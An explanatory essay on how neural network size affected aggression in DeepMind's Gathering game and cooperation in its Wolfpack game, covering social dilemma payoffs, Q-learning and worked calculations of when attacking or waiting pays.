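# How agent capacity affects aggression and cooperation among deep reinforcement learners

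## Social dilemmas played over time, and the agents that learn in them

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each participant has a reason not to. Overfishing and deforestation are standard examples. For decades researchers have studied social dilemmas with small tables of payoffs. More recently, they have also put learning programs, called agents, into a simple video game, let them play many thousands of times and recorded how they come to treat each other.

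In 2017 researchers at DeepMind tested how the size of agents' neural networks affects their behaviour. Agents with larger networks attacked each other more in Gathering, a game of collecting apples, but cooperated more in Wolfpack, a game of joint hunting. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) attributes the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. Judging that explanation requires some game theory and knowledge of how the agents learn.

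### Four payoffs and three games

The simplest model of a social dilemma has two players who each choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, opens with the best-known case. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer both the same deal. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by one year whatever the other does, so two calculating suspects both testify, and each serves a year longer than if both had stayed silent.

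Four letters stand for the possible payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. From the point of view of one player, the table looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | S |
| **Defect** | T | P |

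Leibo and colleagues count such a game as a social dilemma when the payoffs satisfy four conditions, which they took from earlier work by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache:

1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S. Mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. The first of these is greed, a gain from exploiting a cooperator. The second is fear, a loss avoided by not cooperating with a defector.

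The third condition prevents alternation from paying better than cooperation. Two players who meet repeatedly could take turns, each collecting T in one round and S in the next. If T were 7, R were 3 and S were 0, alternating would earn each of them an average of 3.5 a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation, so steady cooperation would no longer be the best joint arrangement. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, trace the condition to early work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it served to rule out this kind of tacit collusion.

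The 2017 paper gives payoffs for three classic games:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma meets the first three conditions because R (3) exceeds both P (1) and S (0), and 2R (6) exceeds T + S (4), so players do better by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. It also has both motives to defect, greed because T exceeds R by 1 and fear because P exceeds S by 1. Chicken and Stag Hunt meet the first three conditions too, but each has only one motive to defect. Chicken has only greed, since a player facing a defector does better to give way and get 1 than to fight and get 0. Stag Hunt has only fear, since nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, but a player who expects betrayal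 is safer defecting.

These differences change a player's best choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does. In Chicken, the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. In Stag Hunt, it is to do the same, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Researchers have not always agreed that all three games are dilemmas. An early definition, which Fatima and colleagues attribute to Dawes, required defection to be best regardless of the other player's choice, and only the Prisoner's Dilemma meets it. Much of the later literature uses a looser definition that includes all three.

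So far both players have faced the same four payoffs. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) let the payoffs differ and apply the conditions to each player separately. In one of their examples, a suspect with a prior conviction serves five extra years whatever happens. This is still a dilemma, because adding a constant to a player's payoffs doesn't change how they compare with each other. But raw scores become a poor guide to who cooperated, because the suspect with the record serves five years after successfully betraying a partner who serves three.

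### What a matrix leaves out

In a matrix game, a player cooperates by making a single choice. Leibo and colleagues list features of real social dilemmas that matrix games ignore, which can be illustrated with two boats that share a fishery. Each crew can limit its catch to a greater or lesser degree over a whole season, so "cooperative" describes a boat's overall behaviour rather than any single cast of the net. The crews' decisions are only roughly simultaneous, because one crew can watch the other's first hauls before deciding how much to catch. Neither crew can see the whole stock of fish or everything the other crew does.

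Matrix games also leave out differences in how hard each choice is to carry out, and the argument about network size depends on those differences. A real player often has to learn what to do and how to do it at the same time, and one choice may take far more skill than the other. Changing the values of R, S, T and P cannot represent this, because the payoffs describe what a behaviour earns once a player has mastered it. Two games with identical matrices can therefore differ in which behaviour a beginner masters first.

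### Markov games and sequential social dilemmas

To put time back in, researchers use Markov games. At every step the game is in some state, all players act at once, and the state and their joint action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward each player receives. Earlier history matters only through the current state. In a partially observable Markov game the players see only part of the state. The formal definition has five parts, and both DeepMind games fill them in similarly:

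- A set of states. In both games a state is an arrangement of agents and other objects on a two-dimensional grid.
- An observation function, O(s, i), which gives what player i sees in state s. Each agent saw a coloured window of 16 by 21 squares that moved and turned with it.
- A set of actions for each player. There were eight: four steps, two turns, firing a beam and standing still.
- A transition function, which gives the probability of each next state.
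- A reward function for each player.

A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, which both players see in full. Markov games also vary in how far the players' interests agree. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes cooperative games, where all players share one reward, from competitive games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games, which include social dilemmas, fall between the two. Each player has its own reward, and the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

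A player's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Its long-term payoff is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the default in the 2017 experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so an agent at the start gave almost no weight to rewards at the end.

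The long-term payoff lets the four conditions extend from matrices to games played over time. A policy that counts as cooperative and one that counts as defecting are played in every pairing. The average return is R when both players follow the cooperative policy and P when both follow the defecting one. In the mixed pairing, the cooperator averages S and the defector averages T. These four averages form an empirical payoff matrix. Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with two separate sets of policies, one cooperating and one defecting, such that the resulting matrix satisfies the four conditions for at least some starting states.

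Because behaviour comes in degrees, the definition classifies policies as cooperative or defecting by thresholds on a measure of behaviour. For Gathering the measure is aggressiveness, roughly how often an agent fires its beam. Policies below a lower threshold, α_c, count as cooperative, and policies above an upper threshold, α_d, count as defecting. If the thresholds were 0.1 and 0.3, for example, a policy with an aggressiveness of 0.05 would cooperate, one with 0.4 would defect, and one with 0.2 would belong to neither set.

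This makes the definition workable, but whether a game counts as a sequential social dilemma then depends partly on the measure, thresholds and policies the researchers happened to use, and not only on the game's rules. The conditions also need to hold only from some states, so a game that qualifies can still contain long stretches in which no player has any reason to defect.

A two-by-two table can't represent a game with more than two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with a Schelling diagram, which plots what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. As in the two-player case, universal cooperation must pay more than universal defection and more than being exploited. Fear means that defecting pays more than cooperating when few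 others cooperate, and greed means that it pays more when many do. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, adopt this formulation for games in which language models have to discover hidden rules.

### Learning from reward

An agent in these games starts out knowing nothing about apples, prey or the other player. It learns by reinforcement, which means that it acts, receives a number as its reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. This is difficult because an action may lead to reward only much later. In Gathering, removing a rival brings no reward in itself and helps only by letting the agent collect apples alone.

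Q-learning deals with delay by estimating, for each state s and action a, the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes a now and acts as well as it can afterwards. This estimate is the Q-value. The method rests on a simple consistency requirement, the Bellman equation: the value of an action now should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′ and receives reward r, it nudges its estimate towards agreement:

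Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and η is the step size. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the agent receives a reward of 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 3, and γ is 0.99. The left side of the Bellman equation is then 2, and the right side is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. With a step size of 0.1, the agent closes a tenth of this gap, raising its estimate from 2 to 2.197. Over many repetitions, value spreads back from the rewarded action to the earlier actions that made the reward possible.

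Du and colleagues note that this procedure provably converges to the correct values if the number of states and actions is finite and the step sizes are suitable. But the proof assumes a separate table entry for every pair of state and action, and a game seen as coloured pixels has far too many states for a table. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the image and outputs an estimated value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method and tested it on seven Atari video games, using the same network design and algorithm for each. The method outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

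The networks in the DeepMind social games were small even by the standards of the time. By default, each had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 32 units each, and eight outputs, one per action. If the layers were fully connected, each network had about 34,000 adjustable weights.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never discover that another action was better, so it sometimes acts at random. The usual scheme is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. In the 2017 experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over training, so agents still chose one action in ten at random late in the process.

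The agent also has a replay buffer, which stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent learns from random samples of these transitions instead of from its latest step alone. Mnih and colleagues give several reasons for this. The agent can use each experience many times, and random sampling breaks up the close resemblance between consecutive frames. Sampling also averages over many past versions of the agent's behaviour, which damps the feedback that arises when its current behaviour determines what it learns from next. Leibo and colleagues kept 100,000 transitions by default and continually discarded the oldest.

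### When the environment is also learning

Everything so far concerns one learner in an environment with fixed rules. The simplest way to add a second is to give each agent its own network and reward and let it treat the other agent as part of its environment. Such agents are called independent learners. The rules of the game stay fixed, but each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agent's behaviour does.

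In the Stag Hunt, suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then earns 4p on average, and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. If p is 0.6, cooperation is worth 2.4 and defection 2.2, so a learner should move towards cooperation. If p falls to 0.4, the values become 1.6 and 1.8, and the learner should move towards defection. The rules are the same, but the better action has changed because the other player was also learning. When the learner adjusts, it changes the values for the other player in turn.

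The effect of a small drift in how often a player cooperates depends on the game. In Stag Hunt, each player's best reply is to match the other, so the drift can grow until both cooperate or both defect. In Chicken, defecting becomes the better choice once a partner cooperates more than half the time, which works against matching. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the values of both actions change, but defection stays ahead by exactly 1 however often the partner cooperates. So even with simple payoffs, where two learners end up can depend on their early, clumsy behaviour, which in a Markov game depends partly on which skills they learn first.

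Moving values undermine the mathematical guarantees behind Q-learning. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, although they often do acceptably well in practice. The replay buffer adds another problem, because an old transition records how the world responded to an action when the other agent behaved differently. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) points out that this stale experience can keep confusing a learner that would otherwise track its partner's changes. The DeepMind team limited the damage by keeping the buffer short and recent, but Foerster and colleagues saw a drawback in this workaround, because the agent then gets less use out of its experience.

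Leibo and colleagues saw the shifting environment as a property of real social life that a model ought to include. They aimed to describe what happens when agents use a given learning rule, not to design a better rule. They also described independence as a kind of bounded rationality, since an agent adapts to what its partner does without reasoning about how the partner learns. This is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's announcement, in which they likened the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economics textbooks. The paper's description is safer, because when two of these agents settle into conflict, the result shows what this learning rule produced. Players who reasoned about each other might have reached a different outcome.

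### Capacity and capability

The 2017 experiment varied the number of hidden units in each agent's network, which the paper suggests one may interpret as "cognitive capacity". Readers may take this phrase to mean more than the experiment supports. Capacity here means network size, which limits how complicated a policy the network can represent. Capability is how well an agent performs, which also depends on its learning algorithm, training and design. A larger network can represent policies that a smaller one cannot, but training may not find them.

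In deep reinforcement learning, larger networks often don't learn better. *Stop Regressing*, a 2024 paper on training value functions, notes that extra parameters usually help in supervised learning, where a network learns from fixed examples, but that enlarging a network can hurt methods that learn values, such as deep Q-networks. Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained image classifiers of different depths, first with fixed labels and then with labels that they reshuffled periodically. Shallow and deep networks learned well with fixed labels. When the labels were reshuffled, shallow networks partly recovered after each change, but deeper ones collapsed because the signal that adjusts the weights faded on its way through the layers. Atari agents showed the same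 decline with depth. The team then added shortcut connections between layers and changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates. The modified agent beat the original in 90 per cent of 57 Atari games.

Those Atari agents played alone, so the result is not evidence that the larger networks of 2017 learned badly. It is still relevant to them, because a second learner creates a changing target, and whether a larger network copes with one depends on design choices unrelated to the game. If social behaviour changes with network size, the cause could therefore be a skill that only the larger network could represent, or a difference in how smoothly the two networks trained.

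The distinction also matters for newer evidence, in which "ability" covers more than network size. Guo and colleagues compare eight language models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to Claude Opus 5.5, chosen to span model families and levels of capability. These models differ in size, training data and training method, among other things. If the stronger models cooperate more or less than the weaker ones, that would be a finding about capability, but it would not show whether network size contributed to the difference.

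## The Gathering game, where larger networks were more aggressive

Gathering is a two-player game on a grid with a patch of apples. The rules are short:

1. An agent that steps onto an apple earns a reward of 1, and the apple disappears.
2. The apple grows back after a fixed number of steps.
3. An agent can fire a beam in a straight line in the direction it is facing.
4. Two hits "tag" an agent. It leaves the game for a fixed number of steps and then returns.
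5. Neither agent gains or loses any reward from the tag itself.

Leibo and colleagues point out that competition over the apples is therefore the only possible motive for firing. Firing is also the only way to do lasting harm to a rival. The apples grow back on a timer no matter how many the agents eat, so overharvesting can't ruin the patch.

*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) also uses the name Gathering, but for a game in which apples grow back faster when more apples are left nearby. Agents that strip a patch in that game may end up with nothing. This is a different dilemma, and results from one game don't carry over to the other.

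Researchers who reuse the 2017 rules tend to fix the two timers. For example, the 2018 paper *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* removes a tagged agent for 20 frames. Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) removes it for 25 steps and regrows apples after 25. Leibo and colleagues varied both timers to see whether conflict would emerge from learning when apples were scarce.

### The set-up shared by both 2017 games

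Gathering and Wolfpack ran on the same game engine, with the same eight actions, 1,000-step episodes and the same default agents. Each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, with itself in blue and its opponent in red. The main Gathering results are from agents trained for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

The controls make shooting harder than picking apples. An agent can step sideways and backwards, so it can reach any apple in view without turning. To hit a rival, it has to line up with the rival, face it and fire, and then do so again, while the rival moves and may leave the agent's view.

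The agents also had no short-term memory, Leibo told Bloomberg in a story that TechCentral ran as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*. Each agent chose its actions based only on what it could see at that moment. An agent returning to the game could not remember that its rival had removed it, so it could not hold a grudge or build trust. Agents could not use strategies that reward past cooperation and punish past defection, which do well in repeated matrix games, unless the relevant past was visible on the screen. Leibo likewise concluded that the agents could not infer intentions.

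### Measuring aggressiveness

To score an agent's aggressiveness, Leibo and colleagues counted how often it fired and divided by the time for which both agents were in play:

aggressiveness = beam actions ÷ steps with both agents in play

An agent that fires 30 times in an episode, with both agents in play for 600 steps, scores 0.05.

The division matters because successful shooting leaves an agent fewer opportunities to shoot. Suppose two agents each fire on one step in ten when a rival is present, and never otherwise. If one agent's rival is present for 900 steps and the other's for 300, they fire 90 and 30 times. By raw count, the first agent looks three times as aggressive, but both score 0.1.

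Agents sometimes fire by chance, since one that chooses among eight actions at random fires on one step in eight. Late in training the agents still acted at random on a tenth of their steps, so an agent that otherwise never fired would fire about once in 80 steps, giving it a score of at least 0.0125. Small differences between scores near this level would mean little.

### Scarce apples and long removals

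After 40 million steps, agents were highly aggressive in environments with scarce apples or long removals, and fired less where apples were plentiful or removals short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's rate of fire did change with further learning, it almost always rose.

Agents fought more when tagged agents were removed for longer. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time "conflict-cost", which can make this result sound odd, but the name describes only the effect on the tagged agent, and a longer removal benefits the shooter more.

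The team then checked whether Gathering met the four payoff conditions for a social dilemma. They treated policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They played these against each other at each combination of the two timers and averaged the returns into an empirical payoff matrix. Some combinations were not dilemmas. Most of the others had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed and fear.

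Greed motivates aggression because an agent that removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. Fear also motivates it, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone in the patch. Two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone. An agent facing an aggressive rival therefore gets more apples by being aggressive too, even though both would do better in peace.

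This depends on whether two agents can tag each other in the same step. Smith and colleagues found that they could in their own open-source version of Gathering. Agents learned to keep locking each other out, so neither collected anything, and the team changed the code to prevent it. If the same thing happened in the 2017 game, two aggressive agents would collect almost no apples, and a peaceful agent that picked up even a few between removals would do better than one that fought back. Agents would then have a reason to attack out of greed but not out of fear, making the game Chicken rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

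### When tagging pays

A small calculation shows how the two timers and an agent's skill combine. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from the experiments.

Suppose two agents sharing a patch collect 0.1 apples each per step, and one agent alone collects 0.2. An agent that removes its rival for 25 steps collects an extra 0.1 apples on each of them, or 2.5 in total. But it has to stop collecting while it lines up its two hits. If this takes 10 steps, it gives up 1.0 apples and comes out 1.5 ahead. If it takes 50 steps, it gives up 5.0 apples and ends up 2.5 behind. So attacking only benefits an agent that can land its hits quickly.

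In general, let s be what each agent collects per step when sharing, a what one agent collects per step alone, N the removal time and h the number of steps needed to score two hits. Then

net gain = N(a − s) − hs

and tagging pays when h is less than N(a − s)/s. In the example this limit is 25 steps. Doubling the removal time to 50 steps doubles the limit as well, so an agent with poor aim has more chance of making a profit. This fits the finding that longer removals led to more firing.

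The effect of abundance depends on how fast one agent can pick apples. Suppose an agent can collect at most 0.5 apples a step, however many there are, because it has to walk between them. In the table, the removal time is still 25 steps and the time needed to hit is still 10.

| Apples supplied per step | Each agent, sharing | One agent, alone | Gain from removal | Cost of aiming | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
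| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | +3.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 3.125 | 3.75 | −0.625 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |

In the last row, each agent is already collecting apples as fast as it can. Removing its rival would free up apples that it has no time to pick, so even an agent with perfect aim has no reason to fire. Leibo and colleagues call settings with this many apples "paradisiacal", and found that even agents that gave the most weight to future rewards did not learn to defect in them.

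The illustration is less good at explaining why firing kept rising as apples became scarcer. Between the first two rows, the net gain falls with scarcity, and the limit on h stays at 25 steps. This mismatch probably arises because the calculation assumes that the agent loses apples with every step it spends aiming. In a nearly bare patch, an agent often has nothing to pick, so it loses no apples by aiming while it waits for the next one. The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't shoot back, and it ignores discounting, which matters because the agent gives up apples to tag its rival before it gains any from the tag.

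### The larger networks fired more

After varying the environment, Leibo and colleagues varied the size of the agents' networks. They trained agents with two network sizes and plotted each size's average rate of fire against the apples' regrowth time. Both groups fired more often as apples became scarcer, and the agents with larger networks fired more at every level of scarcity shown. In Wolfpack, larger networks made agents more cooperative.

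They explain this by arguing that aggression is harder to learn in Gathering than collecting apples. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to track and target it, which they argue takes a larger network. In the illustration, a larger network might produce the agent that needs 10 steps to score its hits, and a smaller one the agent that needs 50. Only the faster agent benefits from attacking, even though both face the same rules and the same apples.

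If this is right, the smaller networks were peaceful because they were bad at shooting. Nothing in the result suggests that they valued peace more, since every agent was rewarded only for its own apples. Small networks might therefore become more aggressive if shooting were made easier, for example with a wider beam or a longer removal.

### What beam use can and can't show

The measure counts shots rather than tags. Suppose one agent takes ten steps and two shots to tag its rival each time the rival returns, while another fires twice every ten steps but always misses. Both score 0.2. If a tag removes a rival for 25 steps, the first agent's rival is missing for 25 of every 35 steps, while the second agent's rival never leaves the game.

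The rate of fire doesn't clearly support the explanation that larger networks were more aggressive because they were more skilled. Better aim gives an agent more reason to attack, but it also lets the agent tag its rival with fewer shots. Larger networks could therefore have fired more whether or not they hit more often. The share of shots that hit would test more directly whether they had learned to aim.

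A measure called peace is based on removals instead. Gallego uses it in a ten-agent version of Gathering, where it is the average number of agents in play at each step. In the two-agent example above, the game with the good shot would score about 1.29 out of 2, and the game with the bad shot would score 2. Peace therefore has the opposite weakness, because an agent that fires constantly and misses counts as peaceful. Using both measures would distinguish trying to remove a rival from succeeding.

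Neither measure can show why an agent fired. In some games with a similar beam, firing can help the group:

- Smith and colleagues trace the beam in their version of Gathering to experiments with people, in which a participant could often pay a fee to fine somebody else.
- *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a 2021 paper, uses an apple game in which a patch stops regrowing once agents have emptied it. Tagging reduces the number of agents picking apples, which can ease the pressure on the patches.
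- *Gossip Agents* (2026) gives agents reputations and treats firing at an agent in good standing as antisocial. Tagging an agent with a bad reputation carries no penalty, because it may be a way of punishing bad behaviour at the shooter's own expense.

These friendlier readings mostly don't apply to the 2017 game. Its apples grow back on a timer, so agents can't overharvest them, and removing a rival doesn't protect the patch. Agents without memory would also struggle to punish any behavior. Beam use is a reasonable measure of hostility here, if "hostility" means only trying to get the other agent out of the way. But it can't distinguish greed from fear, since an agent that attacks a peaceful rival to take its apples can have the same beam-use score as one that shoots first because its rival usually does.

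A low score doesn't show that two agents cooperate well, either. Leibo and colleagues note that peaceful agents may still need to coordinate to collect apples most efficiently, so that they don't both head for the same one. Gallego's results suggest that coordination can matter a great deal in a larger group. In that study, ten agents ran the same program on a map with about 120 places for apples. With a hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple and never fires, the whole group collected 1.29 apples a step. With programs that the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and revised, it averaged about 4.6. One program in the study gave each agent a territory made up of the squares it could reach first, and never fired. Another divided the map into fixed strips and included rules for chasing wounded opponents, which Gallego judged a waste of actions.

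For the peaceful program, Gallego instructed the models to maximise the average reward of agents that all ran the same code. A program gains little by removing a copy of itself, because the copy's lost apples lower the same average. The 2017 agents each learned from their own reward alone, and a rival's lost apples did not lower that reward. Because the objectives differed, the peaceful program is not evidence that more capable agents are less aggressive than those of 2017.

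### The paper and the public account

In DeepMind's announcement, Leibo and colleagues stated the result more simply than in the paper, writing that agents able to carry out more complex strategies try to tag their rivals more often "no matter how we vary the scarcity of apples". This matches the curves for the levels of scarcity plotted, but it can't hold without limit, since an agent has no motive to tag rivals once apples are abundant enough. The announcement also leaves out the effect of removal time, so a reader would learn that scarcity increases conflict but not that a larger gain from tagging a rival does too.

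The announcement also attributes "cognitive capacity" to the agents without the paper's hedge, and it omits a caution about the model's scope. Because this kind of learning is a leading theory of how animals form habits, the paper limits its model to whatever part of cooperation arises "by habit" and excludes conscious deliberation.

News reports went further. Bloomberg called agents with larger networks "more intelligent agents", and ScienceAlert said that DeepMind's system turns "highly aggressive" when it "feels like it's about to lose". But an agent can't lose the game, because its reward is the number of apples it collects and its rival's total doesn't affect that reward. Agents shot more often when apples were scarce because time alone with the apples was worth having, and an agent that was far ahead would have had the same reason to shoot.

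Other commentators thought the result was trivial. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, argued that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment, because an AI in a game that allows shooting will shoot if that helps it win. REINS's *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, said the rules make it fairly obvious why the agents cooperate more in one game than in the other. But the post reversed the network-size results, reporting that larger networks cooperated more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, which suggests that the direction of the effect is not so obvious.

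Loukides is right that the shooting shows no malice and that agents without a beam could not have shot anyone. But every agent had the beam, so being allowed to shoot can't explain why some agents shot much more than others. How often an agent shot depended on how fast the apples grew back, how long a tagged rival stayed out of the game and how large the agent's network was.

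## The Wolfpack game, where larger networks cooperated more

In Wolfpack, two learning agents called wolves hunt a single prey. The game shares its engine, actions and default networks with Gathering, but it has different rules:

1. The wolves chase the prey across a grid.
2. A capture takes place when either wolf touches the prey.
3. If the other wolf is outside the capture radius, a diamond-shaped area around the prey, only the capturing wolf earns a reward, r_lone.
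4. If the other wolf is inside the capture radius, each wolf earns r_team.

Leibo and colleagues justify the larger team reward by explaining that a lone wolf can kill the prey but may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can defend it. The game contains no scavengers and represents their effect through the team reward. The paper describes the reward as proportional to the number of wolves present, which would make r_team twice r_lone, but in the experiments the researchers varied the ratio r_team/r_lone, called the group bonus.

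A wolf loses nothing when its partner joins a capture, because the two don't divide a fixed reward. A selfish wolf therefore has good reason to hunt with its partner. But getting both wolves to the prey takes time that a wolf could have spent hunting alone.

### What the lone-wolf capture rate measures

Leibo and colleagues scored the wolves by taking two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. This equals the share of captures that one wolf made alone, because two minus the number of wolves present is 1 for a solitary capture and 0 for a joint one. For example, if a pair makes 20 captures, 15 of them together, the average number of wolves is (15 × 2 + 5 × 1) ÷ 20 = 1.75, and the score is 0.25, or 5 out of 20. The score ranges from 0, when the wolves make every capture together, to 1, when they make every capture alone.

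The measure is the share of captures made alone, not a rate over time as its name suggests. A pair that makes one joint capture in an episode scores 0, while a pair that makes 30 joint captures and 10 solitary ones scores 0.25, although it hunted together far more often.

The lone-wolf rate also measures how captures happened, not what the wolves were trying to do. A wolf that waits beside the prey for 50 steps, gives up and makes the capture alone gets the same score as one that never waited. A low rate therefore requires some success at hunting together, but a high one can mean either that the wolves preferred to hunt alone or that they kept failing to meet. Aggressiveness in Gathering, by contrast, counts shots whether or not they hit.

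### Bonuses, radii and two ways to cooperate

The wolves learned to catch the prey during training. They made more of their captures together when the group bonus or the capture radius was larger.

The bonus result is better evidence of learned cooperation than the radius result, because a larger radius makes more captures count as joint even if the wolves behave exactly as before. On a square grid, a diamond reaching r squares from its centre contains 2r² + 2r other squares, which is 12 for a radius of 2 and 84 for a radius of 6. On a map with 400 open squares, a partner standing in a random place would be inside the smaller diamond 3 per cent of the time and inside the larger one 21 per cent of the time. These sizes are only illustrative, but the problem arises on any map. Changing the bonus doesn't affect which captures count as joint, so any change in the score must come from the wolves'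 behaviour.

The wolves learned two cooperative strategies. In one, they found each other first and then hunted the prey together. In the other, a wolf that found the prey waited for its partner to arrive before capturing it.

The second strategy may suit these agents well because they have no memory, so a wolf that loses sight of its partner can't recall where the partner was. If both wolves head for the prey, they can meet there without searching for each other. The wolf that arrives first still has to learn to hold back from an immediate reward, but only when its partner is missing.

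### When waiting for a partner pays

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why holding back can be a good or a bad idea.

Suppose a wolf that captures the prey alone earns a reward of 1 after 20 steps, or 0.05 per step. Once it reaches the prey, it can instead wait 20 more steps for its partner. It gets 3 if the partner arrives and 1 if it has to make the capture alone.

| Chance that the partner arrives | Average reward | Steps | Reward per step |
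|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 40 | 0.07 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 40 | 0.04 |

A wolf does better by waiting for its partner if the partner is reliable, and by hunting alone otherwise. The rewards are the same in both cases, so whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how good the wolves are at meeting up.

In general, let t be the time needed to reach the prey, w the extra waiting time and b the reward for a joint capture, with a lone capture still paying 1. Waiting pays when the chance of the partner's arrival exceeds

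w ÷ [t(b − 1)]

In the example, the threshold is 20 ÷ (20 × 2), or 50 per cent. Raising the joint reward from 3 to 5 lowers it to 25 per cent, so even clumsy partners would gain by waiting. This fits the finding that larger bonuses led to more joint captures. Halving the wait to 10 steps also lowers the threshold to 25 per cent, so it helps if partners arrive sooner as well as more reliably. But if the joint reward is only 1.5, the threshold is 200 per cent, and a 20-step wait isn't worthwhile however skilled the partners are.

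In Wolfpack, a wolf that has learned to wait for its partner gains nothing from waiting until the partner has learned to come. Good aim in Gathering, by contrast, helps an agent whatever its rival can do. Early in Wolfpack training, when both wolves wander more or less at random, each has reason to take the prey at once, which deprives the other of chances to learn that waiting can be worthwhile.

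### One hunt, three possible dilemmas

Leibo and colleagues classified the dilemmas in Wolfpack by building empirical payoff matrices, as they had for Gathering. They used wolves trained with a large radius and bonus as cooperators, and wolves trained with a small radius and bonus as defectors. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, but Wolfpack produced all three classic games: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

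A simplified hunt shows how one set of rules can produce all three. Suppose new prey appears after every capture, and a lone capture again gives a reward of 1. One wolf reaches the prey after 20 steps, and the other would need 20 more. Each wolf is equally likely to be first. The calculation above ignored competition for the prey, but here a wolf that hunts alone can take it before its partner arrives.

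- Two lone hunters make a capture every 20 steps and each gets half of them, so P is 0.025 a step.
- Two wolves that wait at the prey make a joint capture every 40 steps, so R is b/40.
- If one waits and the other hunts alone, the lone hunter arrives first half the time and takes the prey. The other half of the time the waiting wolf is first, and the lone hunter turns up 20 steps later and makes a joint capture without meaning to. The average capture takes 30 steps, so T is (1 + b)/60 and S is b/60.

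Suppose the wolves meet before hunting, and that meeting takes 20 steps and the hunt another 20. R is again b/40. If the partner hunts alone, the cooperator keeps looking for it and earns nothing, so S is 0. The partner takes all the prey, so T is 0.05.

| Cooperative strategy | Joint reward b | R | S | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the prey and wait | 1.4 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.025 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
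| Find the prey and wait | 1.8 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.025 | Chicken |
| Meet first | 3 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 | Stag Hunt |

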